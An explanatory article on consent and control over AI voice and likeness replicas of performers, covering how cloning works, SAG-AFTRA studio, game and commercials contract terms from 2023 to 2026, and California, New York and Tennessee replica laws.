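# Consent and control over AI replicas of performers: union contracts and state laws

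## How AI replicas are made and who sets the rules

A digital replica is a computer-made version of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness, used to create performances the person did not give. Film and television studios, game companies and advertisers can make one from recordings, photographs or scans. In the United States, the rules for replicas come from state laws, chiefly those of California, New York and Tennessee, and from contracts between employers and SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 actors, announcers, stunt performers and other media professionals.

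### Copying a voice

Voice replicas come from text-to-speech systems, which turn written words into audio. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) divides such a system into three parts. A text-analysis module expands numbers and abbreviations and works out the pronunciation. An acoustic model then predicts the line's rhythm, intonation and stress, and the timbre that distinguishes one person's voice from another's. Finally, a vocoder turns that prediction into a sound wave. Developers train the whole system on many speakers before anyone uses it to copy a particular voice.

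An engineer can make the system speak as one performer by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on that performer's recordings. The alternative, zero-shot cloning, leaves the trained model unchanged. A separate module, the speaker encoder, converts a short clip into numbers that describe the voice, and the model generates speech to match them.

Neither instant cloning nor fine-tuning needs much audio. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both on a Turkish system for telephone assistants and narration. Instant cloning worked best with 20 to 30 seconds of reference audio, and about two minutes of fine-tuning brought the output much closer to the speaker. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes cloning a voice from three seconds of audio, using models that the Chinese company Alibaba released under an open license. An interview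 or a film trailer therefore contains enough speech to copy the voice of an actor who has never recorded for the person making the copy.

In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), listeners chose between a real recording and a voice clone, so a perfect clone would win half the rounds. On recordings of meetings, Qwen3-TTS won 27.0% or 35.6% of rounds, depending on the cloning method, and none of the three other systems won more than 9.0%. The clones lacked the originals' background sounds, as well as the changes of pace and emotional intensity that are a good part of what a producer pays an actor for. The test used conversational speech and freely available models, though, so it is a weak guide to what a studio could do with hours of clean recordings and a sound editor.

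### Copying a face and body

Visual replicas rest on a similar division between a general model and a particular person. Zielonka, Kirschstein and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build Digital Humans?*, define an avatar as a function, A, that takes in a control signal, C, and produces an image:

image = A(C)

The control signal sets the facial expression or body pose, the camera's viewpoint and, in some systems, the lighting. It cannot change the person's identity, which developers fix earlier, when they build A from images of the performer. To build A, they usually also use a "prior", a general model of human shape, appearance and motion learned from many other people. The prior fills in whatever the images leave out, such as a side of the head that no camera captured.

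Whoever holds a performer's replica can feed it any control signal without further input from the performer. They can make it smile, turn or walk in ways the performer never did on camera.

Building a replica can take anything from a single photograph to footage from many cameras at once. Early methods required synchronized cameras or long video of the subject. The system in *FastGHA* (2026) builds a three-dimensional head from a few photographs in less than a second and animates it in real time, although its developers first had to train a general model on a large set of face data. Film producers can now make a replica without a scanning session, using footage they shot for the picture, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Without a scan, a performer may learn that a replica is being made only if someone has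 a duty to tell them.

### Creation, fixed generation and live operation

It helps to separate three stages in the life of a replica, because the people in charge can do different things at each.

*Creation* covers collecting the recordings or images and training or configuring the model, up to the point where a working replica exists. At this stage the performer can, at least in principle, refuse.

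*Fixed generation* means using the replica to make material that doesn't change afterwards. An editor types a line, the replica generates the audio, and the line goes into an episode, an advertisement or a game file. People can listen before release, throw out a bad take, compare the line with what the performer agreed to, and count how many lines the replica has generated.

In *live operation*, the replica generates its output while the public is using it. In a game, for example, a player talks to a character, a language model writes an answer, and the voice replica speaks it. The term for this in the game contract is "real-time generation." In 2025, Epic Games ran a Darth Vader character in *Fortnite* this way, with the voice of the late James Earl Jones. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. In the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, the smaller model takes 97 milliseconds to produce its first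 sound when handling one request and 299 when handling six at once. These figures exclude the time another model takes to write the words.

Nobody at the company hears a line generated live before the player does, so nobody can judge each sentence beforehand, as an editor does with fixed material. The company can restrict topics, filter the text or switch the character off, but these controls apply either to whole categories of speech in advance or to particular incidents afterward.

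The same replica can pass through all three stages without further work by the performer, and a rule that works well at one stage may do little at the next. For example, requiring a company to ask before scanning a performer does not determine which lines the replica will later speak. A requirement to describe the planned dialogue is easy to meet when a script exists, but much harder when the dialogue will depend on players' questions. It therefore matters which of the three stages each contract clause or statute covers.

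### How a collective agreement works

Most of the detailed rules are in collective agreements, which are contracts that a union negotiates with employers on behalf of everyone who does a certain kind of work for them. A collective agreement binds the employers that sign it, known as signatories, and covers the performers they hire for that work, including some who have not yet joined the union.

Employers usually bargain as a group. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for the studios and streaming services, as Screen Daily notes, and the Joint Policy Committee negotiates for major national advertisers and their agencies. For video games, ScreenHub's *SAG-AFTRA has ratified its 2025 Video Game Agreement* lists nine companies on the employers' side, including Activision, Electronic Arts, Take 2 and the game arm of Warner Bros. When negotiators reach a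 tentative deal, the union's national board reviews it, and then the members vote on it and can approve it by a simple majority of the votes cast.

Producers must sign union agreements to hire union actors. SAG-AFTRA's *What is Global Rule One?* explains that members may not work anywhere in the world for an employer that has not signed an agreement with the union, if a national agreement exists for that kind of work. But a software company that clones a voice from public recordings hires no one, so it doesn't need to sign and has no obligations to the performer under any union agreement. A few such companies have signed anyway. In January 2024, SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Replica Studios, an AI voice company, on replicas of voices in video games.

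The agreements set minimum pay, called scale, for a unit of work such as a day or a recording session. The Association of Talent Agents reports that minimum rates under the current studio contract rise by 3% on July 1 of each year from 2026 to 2029. A performer's individual contract can provide more money or set tighter limits on what a producer may do with a replica, but it cannot go below the minimum.

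For some subjects, the union contract sets pay thresholds, or "money breaks", above which employers and performers can bargain freely. For example, series contracts signed from July 2027 have a threshold of $70,000 per episode of a half-hour show for bargaining over options for further seasons. Stars have the lawyers and leverage to negotiate their own terms, but an actor hired for a day generally gets little beyond the minimum, so most performers depend on the union's replica clauses.

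These agreements also provide for residuals and arbitration, both of which matter for replicas. Residuals are extra payments for showing a production beyond the use that the first payment covered. SAG-AFTRA's *What is a residual?* gives the example of a cinema film, which earns its actors residuals once it goes to television, DVD or streaming. Disputes over the contract are usually settled by arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears both sides and rules in place of a court.

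Arbitration depends on having a contract in force. During the 2023 dispute, SAG-AFTRA (2023) told members that many terms of the terminated 2020 studio contract still applied to their work, but the arbitration clause did not. The union could not arbitrate claims that arose after the termination unless the producers separately agreed, so performers lost the usual way to enforce the rights they still had.

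Federal labor law requires employers to bargain with the union that represents their workers, but it does not require them to accept any particular term. If a union believes that an employer has ignored this duty, for instance by changing working conditions without bargaining, it can file an unfair labor practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law and decides whether someone broke it. Disputes over whether someone broke the union contract go to an arbitrator.

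### What state law adds

Unlike a contract, a statute can bind people who never signed anything. State laws on replicas work in two main ways. Some limit which contract terms are enforceable. In California and New York, a clause that lets an employer use a replica can be void if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, which helps performers who have already signed overly broad contracts. Other laws let people bring claims against those who used their voice or likeness without permission. These laws build on the right of publicity, a person's right to control certain uses of their name, image or voice. Tennessee extended its version with AI copies in mind. Coverage varies by state. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (July 2024) pointed to gaps in existing protection and recommended that Congress prohibit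 knowingly distributing unauthorized replicas of anyone, performer or not.

### Strikes and contracts, 2023 to 2026

SAG-AFTRA won its first replica rules in a studio contract through a strike. Film and television actors stopped work on July 14, 2023, and returned on November 9, the day after negotiators reached a deal. Members ratified it on December 5 by 78.33% to 21.67%, with a turnout of 38.15%. According to the union, the contract required producers to get a performer's consent to create a replica and, separately, informed consent to use it.

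Video game performers waited longer for a new contract. Their old one had lapsed when SAG-AFTRA called a strike from July 26, 2024, with protection against AI as a central demand. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on June 9, 2025, and the union suspended the strike two days later, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. Members approved the contract on July 9 by 95.04% to 4.96%, Takahashi reports in *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*. Its formal term runs from November 2022 to October 31, 2028, according to Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. It is also the agreement that explicitly addresses real-time generation, requiring employers to state in a request for consent whether they plan to use the replica that way.

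In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA announced that members had approved new commercials contracts by 96.90% to 3.10%, with detailed terms on consent and pay for AI uses. The main contract runs for three years from April 1, 2025. Its new provisions include a definition of "producer" that covers advertisers and agencies (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), so a producer's duties can fall on the brand as well as on the company that shoots the advertisement.

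The studio contract came up for renewal in 2026, this time without a strike. Talks opened on February 9, broke off on March 15, resumed on April 27 and ended in a deal on May 2, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Members ratified it on June 4 with 91.42% in favor, but turnout was only 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 18% of eligible members therefore voted yes, compared with about 30% in 2023. The margin was larger than in 2023, but turnout was much lower, so the result is poor evidence that enthusiasm for the terms had grown.

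This contract lasts four years, from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2030, instead of the usual three. The studios and streamers proposed the extra year for stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), and the union agreed once the employers had made it worthwhile. The union must therefore wait a year longer than usual to renegotiate the whole contract. In 2026 it had to clarify that the 2023 protections also cover replicas made without a scan, and any similar gap that appears now could remain until 2030.

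## What counts as a digital replica

A producer needs a performer's consent, and may owe payment, only if what the producer creates meets the relevant definition of a replica. Union negotiators and state legislators have written several definitions, which differ mainly in where the source material must come from and how closely the result must resemble the performer.

### The studio contract

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum of agreement that ended that year's strike, is the source of the studio contract's definitions. It defined an employment-based digital replica as a digital copy of a performer's voice or likeness made in connection with the performer's job on a film or series. The copy had to be made with the performer's "physical participation" and for the purpose of portraying the performer in footage or sound "in which the performer did not actually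 perform".

An independently created digital replica must be intended to give, and must give, the clear impression of a real performer whose voice or likeness is recognizable as that of an identifiable person. It must play a character rather than the performer, and the performer must have no employment arrangement for that role in the picture. For example, a studio would be using one if it built a young version of a retired star from old interviews and cast it in a film. But a replica that a studio makes during an actor's work on one film remains employment-based when the studio uses it in another.

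The requirement of physical participation left a gap. If a studio built a replica from a film's footage of an actor, without a scan, it could argue that the replica was not employment-based because the actor had taken no part in making it. The replica would not be independently created either, because the actor was employed on the film in that role. The 2026 contract closes this gap by treating a replica that a studio makes from the picture's own footage as employment-based, with all the protections that follow, according to the Association of Talent Agents.

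The clarification also applies to background actors, or extras, though the contract defines their replicas separately. That definition excludes "tiling", which means duplicating filmed extras to fill out a crowd.

The rules on using an employment-based replica apply only when the replica gives the clear impression that the performer actually did the work. A footnote in the 2023 text excludes scenes in which the performer is not recognizable, such as those with a masked character, and feats that no human could attempt without serious risk to life or health. These are large exclusions for stunt performers, who often work with their faces hidden.

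### The game contract

The game contract treats voices and bodies separately. The definitions appear in the employers' offer of May 9, 2025, the *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), which SAG-AFTRA published. Lawyers' summaries of the ratified contract describe the same basic structure. A vocal digital replica can generate new vocal performances in a specific performer's voice. To qualify, it must be made primarily from that performer's work under the game contract and must generate, in place of the performer, lines the performer never recorded. Those lines must be "objectively identifiable" as that person, "including in the role of a character".

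A visual digital replica must meet similar conditions, but the definition covers only new performances in specific roles in "scripted cinematic content", the film-like scenes that interrupt play. It therefore excludes a copy of how a performer runs or fights during ordinary play.

In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA had proposed a different test of identity, which would cover any replica that was identifiable as a performer, or attributable to one, through contracts or other "regular business records" (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The union's animation contract already used this standard. The union argued that game actors mostly play characters that nobody would identify as them. Payroll records show who voiced an ogre, for example, even if the public wouldn't recognize the actor.

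SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) shows that the employers rejected the idea and that the union had conceded the point by May. The ratified contract does not clearly define "objectively identifiable", according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), so producers and the union may disagree about whether a performance qualifies.

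According to SAG-AFTRA, the employers confirmed during the talks that a "specific" performer meant a one-to-one relationship between a character and an actor. Under that reading, a model that blends two actors' voices might not count as a replica of either.

An independently created replica has to meet more conditions in games than in films:

- The performer must have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years, but must have no job under the game contract on the game in question.
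- The developer must have made the replica from performances outside the game contract, such as a podcast interview, or by prompting an AI system with the performer's name.
- The new performance must be work that the game contract would have covered if the performer had done it in person.
- The output must be objectively identifiable as the performer.

Work under any SAG-AFTRA contract satisfies the three-year rule, so a film actor who has never worked on a game can qualify, but an actor who retired four years ago cannot, even if the voice is well known. SAG-AFTRA called several of these conditions "gates" and pointed out that the contract would not protect a replica that failed any one of them. The union read the employers' proposal to mean that a replica would fail if the system was prompted with the character's name instead of the actor's.

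A replica's class affects pay, because the contract sets minimum rates for vocal and visual replicas but mostly leaves the price of independently created ones to negotiation. According to Davis+Gilbert, a replica no longer counts as independently created if it makes even "de minimis" use of recordings made under the game contract. The firm adds that the union has given no clear guidance on how much material counts as "de minimis".

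Both classes can be used for real-time generation. The contract's definition of real-time generation covers only voiced dialogue in a publicly released game, so lines that a replica generates during production do not count. The union tried to replace "voiced dialogue" with "vocal material", because monster noises and grunts of effort are not necessarily dialogue, but the contract still uses the narrower phrase.

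### Three state definitions

California and New York define digital replicas to determine which contract clauses are void. Tennessee defines a voice in a law on who can sue over its use.

California Labor Code section 927 defines a digital replica as a "computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers cases where the person did not perform, and cases where the person did perform but someone materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance.

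New York's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), section 5-302 of the General Obligations Law, instead covers only simulations so close that a layperson could not readily distinguish them from the person's authentic voice or likeness. An earlier draft of California's *CA AB2602* contained the same layperson test, but legislators replaced that test before the bill became law.

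California's definition depends partly on recognition, while New York's depends on whether people can tell the copy from the original. A listener may recognize whose voice a clone imitates and still hear that it is artificial. In the listening test on recordings of meetings, listeners usually chose real speech over even the best clone. If a New York judge compared recordings this way, a clone of that quality could fall outside the statute even if everyone in court recognized the actor.

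A flawless copy of an unknown actor meets New York's test, even though no member of the public could name her. It is unclear whether the copy is "readily identifiable" under California's statute, which does not specify whether the public must be able to identify it or only people who know her work.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, *House Bill No. 2091* (2024), has the broadest wording. It defines a voice as any sound "readily identifiable and attributable" to a particular individual, whether actual or simulated. The sound need not be realistic or come from a computer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) asked whether people might therefore use the law against cover bands and celebrity impersonators, and expected that courts would have to decide how to apply the identification test.

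| Definition | Source of the replica | Required resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Studio contract, employment-based | The performer's job on a production, with or without a scan | For the rules on use: clear impression that the performer did the work |
| Studio contract, independently created | Any source, if the performer has no job in that role | Recognizable as an identifiable performer |
| Game contract, vocal or visual | Mainly work under the game contract | Objectively identifiable as the performer |
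| Game contract, independently created | Other performances, or a prompt with the performer's name | Objectively identifiable as the performer |
| California | Any computer-generated representation | Highly realistic and readily identifiable |
| New York | Any digital simulation | A layperson could not readily distinguish it from the real voice or likeness |
| Tennessee (voice only) | Any sound, actual or simulated | Readily identifiable and attributable |

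### Editing, processing and the script

Producers edited performances long before they could generate them, and both union contracts still allow such editing. The 2023 studio terms allow post-production changes without consent for purposes such as noise reduction, timing, continuity, wardrobe and "pitch or tone". A producer can tone down a scene to meet a broadcaster's stricter standards, or remove a conversation about a plane crash from the version it sells to airlines. These exceptions apply to recorded performances and employment-based replicas, but not to independently created replicas.

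The list is mostly technical, but it also includes "an adjustment in dialogue or narration". "Adjustment" suggests a small change, but the clause doesn't limit how many words a producer may replace.

In games, the equivalent exception covers "processing practices", which include pitch adjustment, noise reduction and character rigging (building a digital skeleton that animators can move). The union accepted the exception so that developers could continue to use established techniques, such as recording an actor saying separate words and phrases that the game joins into sentences in response to the player's actions. The exception does not cover software that generates the words themselves in the actor's voice, which counts as using a replica.

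California's statute has a narrower exclusion for sampling, remixing and remastering that the copyright holder has authorized. The copyright holder is often a studio or record company, so the performer may have no say.

The studio contract also lets a producer alter a performance, or use an employment-based replica in the film it was made for, without consent if the result remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". For example, a producer can repair a word drowned out by a passing truck without asking the actor's permission. The employers' May 2025 offer for games contained a similar exception.

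The 2023 wording, however, left unclear which script counted. Suppose an actor plays a police officer who refuses a bribe. After she has gone home, the writers change the scene so that the officer accepts it, and an editor generates the new line with the actor's replica. The studio could argue that the scene was still "as scripted" because it followed the revised pages, even though the actor had never seen them and might have turned down the part if she had.

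The 2026 contract therefore limits "scripted" to a script the performer received on or before the last day she performed the scene. According to the Association of Talent Agents, this rules out relying on a later script or one she never received. If she has the new pages when she returns for a reshoot, they count, because she can object before performing them.

The change does not settle every case. Suppose the original script contained an insult that the actor persuaded the director to cut during filming. A studio could argue from the words "and/or" that generating the insult later keeps the scene as scripted, even though it departs from what she performed. The script date also does not limit the separate exception for adjustments in dialogue.

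### Synthetics

The studio contract defines a "synthetic" as an AI character that gives the clear impression of being a human performer, is not recognizable as any identifiable performer, and is not voiced by a human. The rules on synthetics apply only when one takes a human role, so they do not cover a dragon or a talking car.

Under the 2023 terms, a producer that wanted to use a synthetic in place of a union performer had to notify SAG-AFTRA and give it an opportunity to bargain. The producer needed an individual performer's consent only if it put the performer's name and a facial feature in a prompt and the synthetic's eyes, nose, mouth or ears were recognizable as that performer's; a recognizable voice was not enough.

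Under the 2026 contract, producers also agree that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a role that a human would otherwise perform unless it brings "significant additional value" to the picture. According to the Association of Talent Agents, they must also show this value compared with a digital replica. For example, if a producer says that a scene is too dangerous for an actor, the union can ask why a replica of the actor would not work.

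In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, argues that this comparison protects performers' consent and pay. He says replicas and synthetics can do nearly the same things, but a replica is based on a union performer who has a right to consent and to be paid. If a replica would do the job as well as a synthetic, the producer has to use a replica or hire an actor.

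The union had been expected to seek a payment into a compensation fund equal to what a member would have earned in the role. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios still considered the use of synthetic performers hypothetical.

The main objection to the agreed rule is that the contract does not define "significant additional value". The value must be to the picture, so the union can argue that savings on wages don't count. A producer might reply that the money it saved on one character paid for better effects elsewhere, and an arbitrator would have to decide without a definition. Crabtree-Ireland thinks the uncertainty deters studios, since one that guesses wrong may owe damages. He also expects bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month, which a producer would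 have to fit into its shooting schedule.

That deterrent is more convincing for a leading role, which the union is bound to notice, than for a character with two lines. The rule also treats digital replication as a form of human performance, so it does more to ensure that some performer consents and is paid than to preserve a day's work on set.

### One voice under every test

Suppose a producer trains a voice model on an actor's recordings, generates new lines, and lowers the pitch until only four listeners in ten recognize her.

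If the producer is a studio using the model for her own character in a film she has just shot, the studio contract probably covers that use. The model is an employment-based replica, even without a scan. Viewers see her face and assume that she spoke the lines, whether or not they could recognize the voice alone. The studio can lower the voice under the exception for pitch, but it would need her consent or another exception for the new lines.

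The result is less certain if another studio trains the model on her podcast interviews and gives the voice to an AI-generated detective. An independently created replica must be recognizable as the actor, and its maker must intend it to be. A studio that lowered the pitch to disguise her could deny intending this. But if the detective is not recognizable as her, it may count as a synthetic performer, in which case the studio must bargain with the union, although the actor herself may receive nothing. The studio would not have to bargain if it gave the voice to a dragon instead.

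For a game, the parties would dispute whether the performer was "objectively identifiable". The word "objectively" implies that the employer's own opinion is not enough, but the figure of four listeners in ten could support either side. The developer might also argue that pitch adjustment is a processing practice, although that would not explain who performed the new lines. Under the union's business-records proposal, the training files would have resolved the dispute. If the developer had used only the performer's podcast interviews, she would also have to meet the three-year rule.

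Lowering the pitch is most effective at avoiding New York's definition. A layperson comparing the generated lines with the actor's normal speech would notice the difference, so the voice would probably fall outside the statute. The actor's lawyer could respond that an actor has more than one authentic voice and that she has used this lower one in other roles. In California, the voice may still be highly realistic, since a deeper voice can sound just as human, but she would struggle to show that it is readily identifiable when most listeners do not recognize it.

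Tennessee's definition has no exception for changes of pitch, and it does not matter how artificial the voice sounds. The producer's training records might help the actor prove that the voice is attributable to her, but they would not be enough on their own because the statute also requires the voice to be readily identifiable.

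## What performers consent to, and when

When a producer needs a performer's consent for a replica, the union contracts specify how it must ask, how early, and how much it must tell them first.

### Form and notice

In film and television, a performer may face two separate requests. One is to help make the replica, usually by being scanned. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members on the 2023 studio terms, explains that the producer must give notice and get consent at least 48 hours before the scan. A producer who hires the performer later than that must ask at the time of hiring.

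The other request is for permission to use the replica, and it must include a reasonably specific description of the intended use. An actor could agree to be scanned for a fall from a roof and later refuse to let the replica deliver a new speech.

Both requests must be "clear and conspicuous". According to the bulletin, a producer can use a rider (a separate page attached to the contract) or put the clause in bold or capital letters. A related SAG-AFTRA television agreement is more specific about consent to make a replica, requiring the performer to sign or initial the clause separately or sign a separate document. Initials beside a clause are good evidence that the performer saw it, but not that she felt free to refuse.

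The game contract has a similar rule. The employers' May 2025 offer would have accepted a ticked box as well as a signature or initials, but Technology Law, describing the full text of the final contract, mentions only a separate document or a specifically signed rider. The offer set no 48-hour period and required only that the employer get consent before using the replica.

In advertising, the 48-hour period applies before a performer's services for creating or using a replica, and it is shorter for late hires, according to DLA Piper's *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025). The firm's lawyers negotiated the contract for the advertisers. A producer can get consent in a separate signed document or through a standard form, the Digital Replica Rider. The union and the advertisers were supposed to draft that form together, but it was not ready when the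 contract took effect, according to Mondaq's *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract*, so producers at first had to write their own.

According to SAG-AFTRA's bulletin on the studio terms, the employer owns a replica made in connection with a performer's job, just as it owns the footage. But the employer can't use the replica in another project without the performer's consent and, in most cases, further payment. The union compares this to the rule on film clips, which a studio owns but can't reuse without asking and paying the performer.

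### What a game developer must disclose

Developers like to keep unreleased games secret. Under the disclosure rules in the employers' offer, a developer asking to use an independently created replica could identify the game by a code name and require the performer to keep the information confidential.

Performers must nevertheless learn a good deal before they agree. The summary of the contract that members voted on, as described in Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI*, and the law firms' accounts of the final text include these items:

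- the genre of the game
- whether it is based on an existing work, such as a film or novel
- whether the performer would be reprising a role from an earlier game
- the size of the role
- whether the material includes profanity, sexual or violent content, or racial slurs
- whether the developer will use the replica for real-time generation

The warnings about content matter more for a replica than for an ordinary recording session, where an actor who finds a slur in her script can stop and object. If the developer uses her replica to generate the line, she may not hear it until the game is on sale.

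Some of the categories are broad. For independently created replicas, the employers' offer divided all games into four groups, one of which was "fighting/shooter". An actor could learn that she would be in a violent shooter without learning whether she would play a medic or a torturer. The offer also required the developer to disclose the genre and sensitive content only as far as it knew them at the time. The disclosure about real-time generation was not limited in this way, but it required only a yes or no, which reveals little about what the character will say.

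According to Slator, consent automatically becomes invalid if the use of the replica no longer matches the description. Developers therefore have a reason to describe a role broadly, so that they don't have to go back to the performer later. Performers have the opposite interest, and the two sides are left to argue over what counts as "reasonably specific."

### Permission for later projects

A studio must get new consent before using a replica in a different project or in a way the performer didn't agree to. For example, if it made an actor's replica for a crime series, it must get the actor's consent again before putting the replica in a spin-off film.

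The game contract also requires the developer to get consent before it uses the replica in another game, and the developer can't get that consent when it first hires the performer. Technology Law explains the ban as protection against pressure to sign away broad rights before the job has begun. At that point the performer wants the work and can't know what the later games will contain. If the developer asks later about a particular game, she can judge the actual role, and she can ask for more money if players have come to associate the character with her voice.

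Franchises are an exception: if the developer identifies a game as part of a franchise, it can ask the performer at first hiring for consent to use the replica in the franchise's other games. It must give a reasonably specific description, which might cover the type of character, the context, the dialogue and the gameplay. Under the employers' offer, the two sides also had to agree on pay for each game. An actor hired for the first part of a planned trilogy could consent on her first day to appear as a replica in all three.

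This exception is large because a developer is most likely to want a character's voice again in a sequel. Requiring agreement on pay for each game reduces the harm, but the actor still consents at a time when, under the general rule, she is considered too exposed to pressure.

The commercials contract goes further and routinely allows advance consent. According to DLA Piper, a producer can get a performer's permission to use a replica in advertisements it has not yet hired them for. The description must cover those performances. The advertisements must be for the same advertiser and product line, and their production must begin within the original advertisement's maximum period of use. The contract text (SAG-AFTRA, 2025) sets this period at 24 months, starting ten business days after on-camera filming begins.

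The same contract's editing rules treat a plug-in air freshener and a reed diffuser as one product line. If the same reading applies to replicas, an actor hired for a single plug-in advertisement could agree at the outset to let her replica advertise diffusers almost two years later. She knows more about those advertisements than a game actor knows about an unwritten sequel, because the brand and type of product are fixed, but she can't know whether the brand will be in a scandal by then.

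| | Studio contract | Game contract | Commercials contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 48 hours before a scan, or at hiring if that is later | Before the replica is used | 48 hours before services for creation or use, or less for late hires |
| Form | Rider, or clause in bold or capitals | Separate document or specifically signed rider | Digital Replica Rider or separate signed document |
| Later projects | New consent for each project | No consent at first hiring, except within an identified franchise | Advance consent for the same advertiser and product line, for about two years |

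### A vague clause and a specific one

Suppose a developer hires an actor to voice Captain Marr, who runs a ferry in a fantasy game. It could ask her to sign this clause:

> Performer agrees that Developer may create a digital replica of her voice and use it in the Game and in any related work, in whatever manner Developer chooses.

Or it could offer her this one:

> Performer agrees that Developer may use a replica of her voice to generate up to 200 lines for Captain Marr in the game code-named Lantern, a role-playing game not based on any earlier work. Developer's writers will write every line before release. Marr will give directions, describe the weather and warn of attacks. The lines may include mild swearing and references to violence, but no sexual content or slurs. Developer will not use the replica for real-time generation, for another character or outside Lantern.

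Read purely as written, the two clauses permit very different things.

| Planned use | Vague clause | Specific clause |
|---|---|---|
| Forty new storm warnings | Allowed | Allowed, within the limit of 200 lines |
| A love scene in an update | Allowed | Not allowed |
| The voice of the game's villain | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Live conversation with players | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A television series based on the game | Allowed, as a "related work" | Not allowed |

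Under the game contract, the developer probably couldn't rely on the vague clause, because it omits the genre, the sensitive content and any mention of real-time generation. Under the employers' offer, a developer that left out required information had to get separate consent. Without a union contract, the actor has to rely on state law, which can void some clauses of this kind in California and New York.

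Under the specific clause, the developer's writers can't add the love scene without going back to the actor, who may refuse or ask for more money. But the clause describes only each line, not the scene around it, so the developer could still play her cheerful weather report over a massacre.

Producers do offer terms as broad as the vague clause. The British performers' union Equity warned members about one such offer in *Urgent Information on Galaxy Video Game Casting* (October 2026). For a one-off fee, the performer would assign all rights in their voice, likeness and performance to the game's publisher. The publisher could use the recordings to train AI models, and could use the voice in any way, anywhere and forever. Equity pointed out that the publisher could even make the voice express opinions that the performer would have refused to record.

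### The 2026 studio changes

The current studio contract adds a requirement that the producer have an "articulable business reason", meaning one it can put into words, before asking to scan a performer. But according to the Association of Talent Agents, the producer does not have to volunteer that reason when it hires the performer.

A planned stunt would presumably qualify as a reason to scan a performer. It is less clear whether a producer could scan the whole cast in case it later wanted to change a scene. If an arbitrator accepted that reason, the rule would exclude very little. The rule should at least discourage scanning out of habit, since a producer has to be ready to explain its scans if asked.

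The condition concerns consent to a scan. A producer that builds a replica from the film's own footage never asks for that consent, so the condition does not seem to apply. The performer's main protection is then the separate requirement of consent to use the replica.

The 2023 terms exempted dubbing from that requirement, so a producer could use a replica to translate a performance into another language without asking the performer. The 2026 contract removes this exemption, but only for productions that begin principal photography on or after July 1, 2027. If a film starts shooting in June 2027, the exemption still applies, even if the studio doesn't dub it until 2028.

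An actor has good reason to want a say in dubbing. If she doesn't speak Hungarian, she can't check what her replica says in a Hungarian dub or whether the translation has turned a joke into an insult. The new rule lets her refuse, or agree only if a translator she trusts reviews the lines.

The contract prohibits producers from using a minor's replica to depict the child nude or in simulated sexual activity. The ban doesn't depend on consent, so a parent can't waive it.

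Another of the 2026 changes, which is not about replicas, also governs when performers give consent. A producer can make an audition recording public only with the performer's written consent, obtained at the time of use. An actor still hoping for the part therefore can't sign away that right at the audition.

### Death, satire and other exceptions

In games, consent that a performer gives during her lifetime remains valid after her death unless she expressly limited it when she gave it. Without such a limit, the developer can keep using the replica within the original description and does not need new consent from her family.

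If the developer asks only after the performer has died, it needs consent from whoever legally represents her rights, such as her estate. Under the employers' offer, the union could consent instead if nobody could identify or find that representative. This avoids a deadlock, but the union may then have to judge what a member it never consulted would have wanted.

Some uses need no consent. For independently created replicas in games, these include uses that the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech, would protect. The contract mentions comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, docudramas, and historical or biographical works. A developer could make a satirical game about Hollywood and generate a famous actor's voice without asking him, provided the First Amendment would protect that use. Anyone deciding a dispute over this exception would first have to decide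 whether it would.

According to Davis+Gilbert, this exception covers only independently created replicas. A developer that builds a replica from an actor's sessions under the game contract can't avoid asking for the actor's consent by calling the result a parody.

Under a different exception, the developer doesn't have to ask the performer if it gets an independently created replica from a third party she has authorized, such as a platform that licenses AI voices. Whether she learns the game's genre or content then depends on her agreement with the platform, so she should negotiate those disclosures there.

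Developers can also use a replica without consent for pre-production material, such as temporary dialogue, if they have already hired the performer for the same franchise. Davis+Gilbert notes that this exception doesn't cover anything released to the public.

Advertisers have a less precise exception. According to DLA Piper, they may keep using established digital techniques, including some that involve AI, to replicate or alter performances in line with "historical practices". A producer and the union could easily disagree about when an improved version of an old editing tool stops being a historical practice.

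### Britain's Equity–Pact deal

In November 2026, Equity announced a proposed agreement with Pact, the trade body for British film and television producers. The agreement covers featured artists and stunt performers. It gives producers permission to use an actor's replica for a specific project instead of "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026).

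The contract matters more in Britain than a similar one would in California. British law gives people no general right to their own image, according to a government report cited in EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). A British actor whose contract allows unlimited use of a replica therefore has fewer other legal protections.

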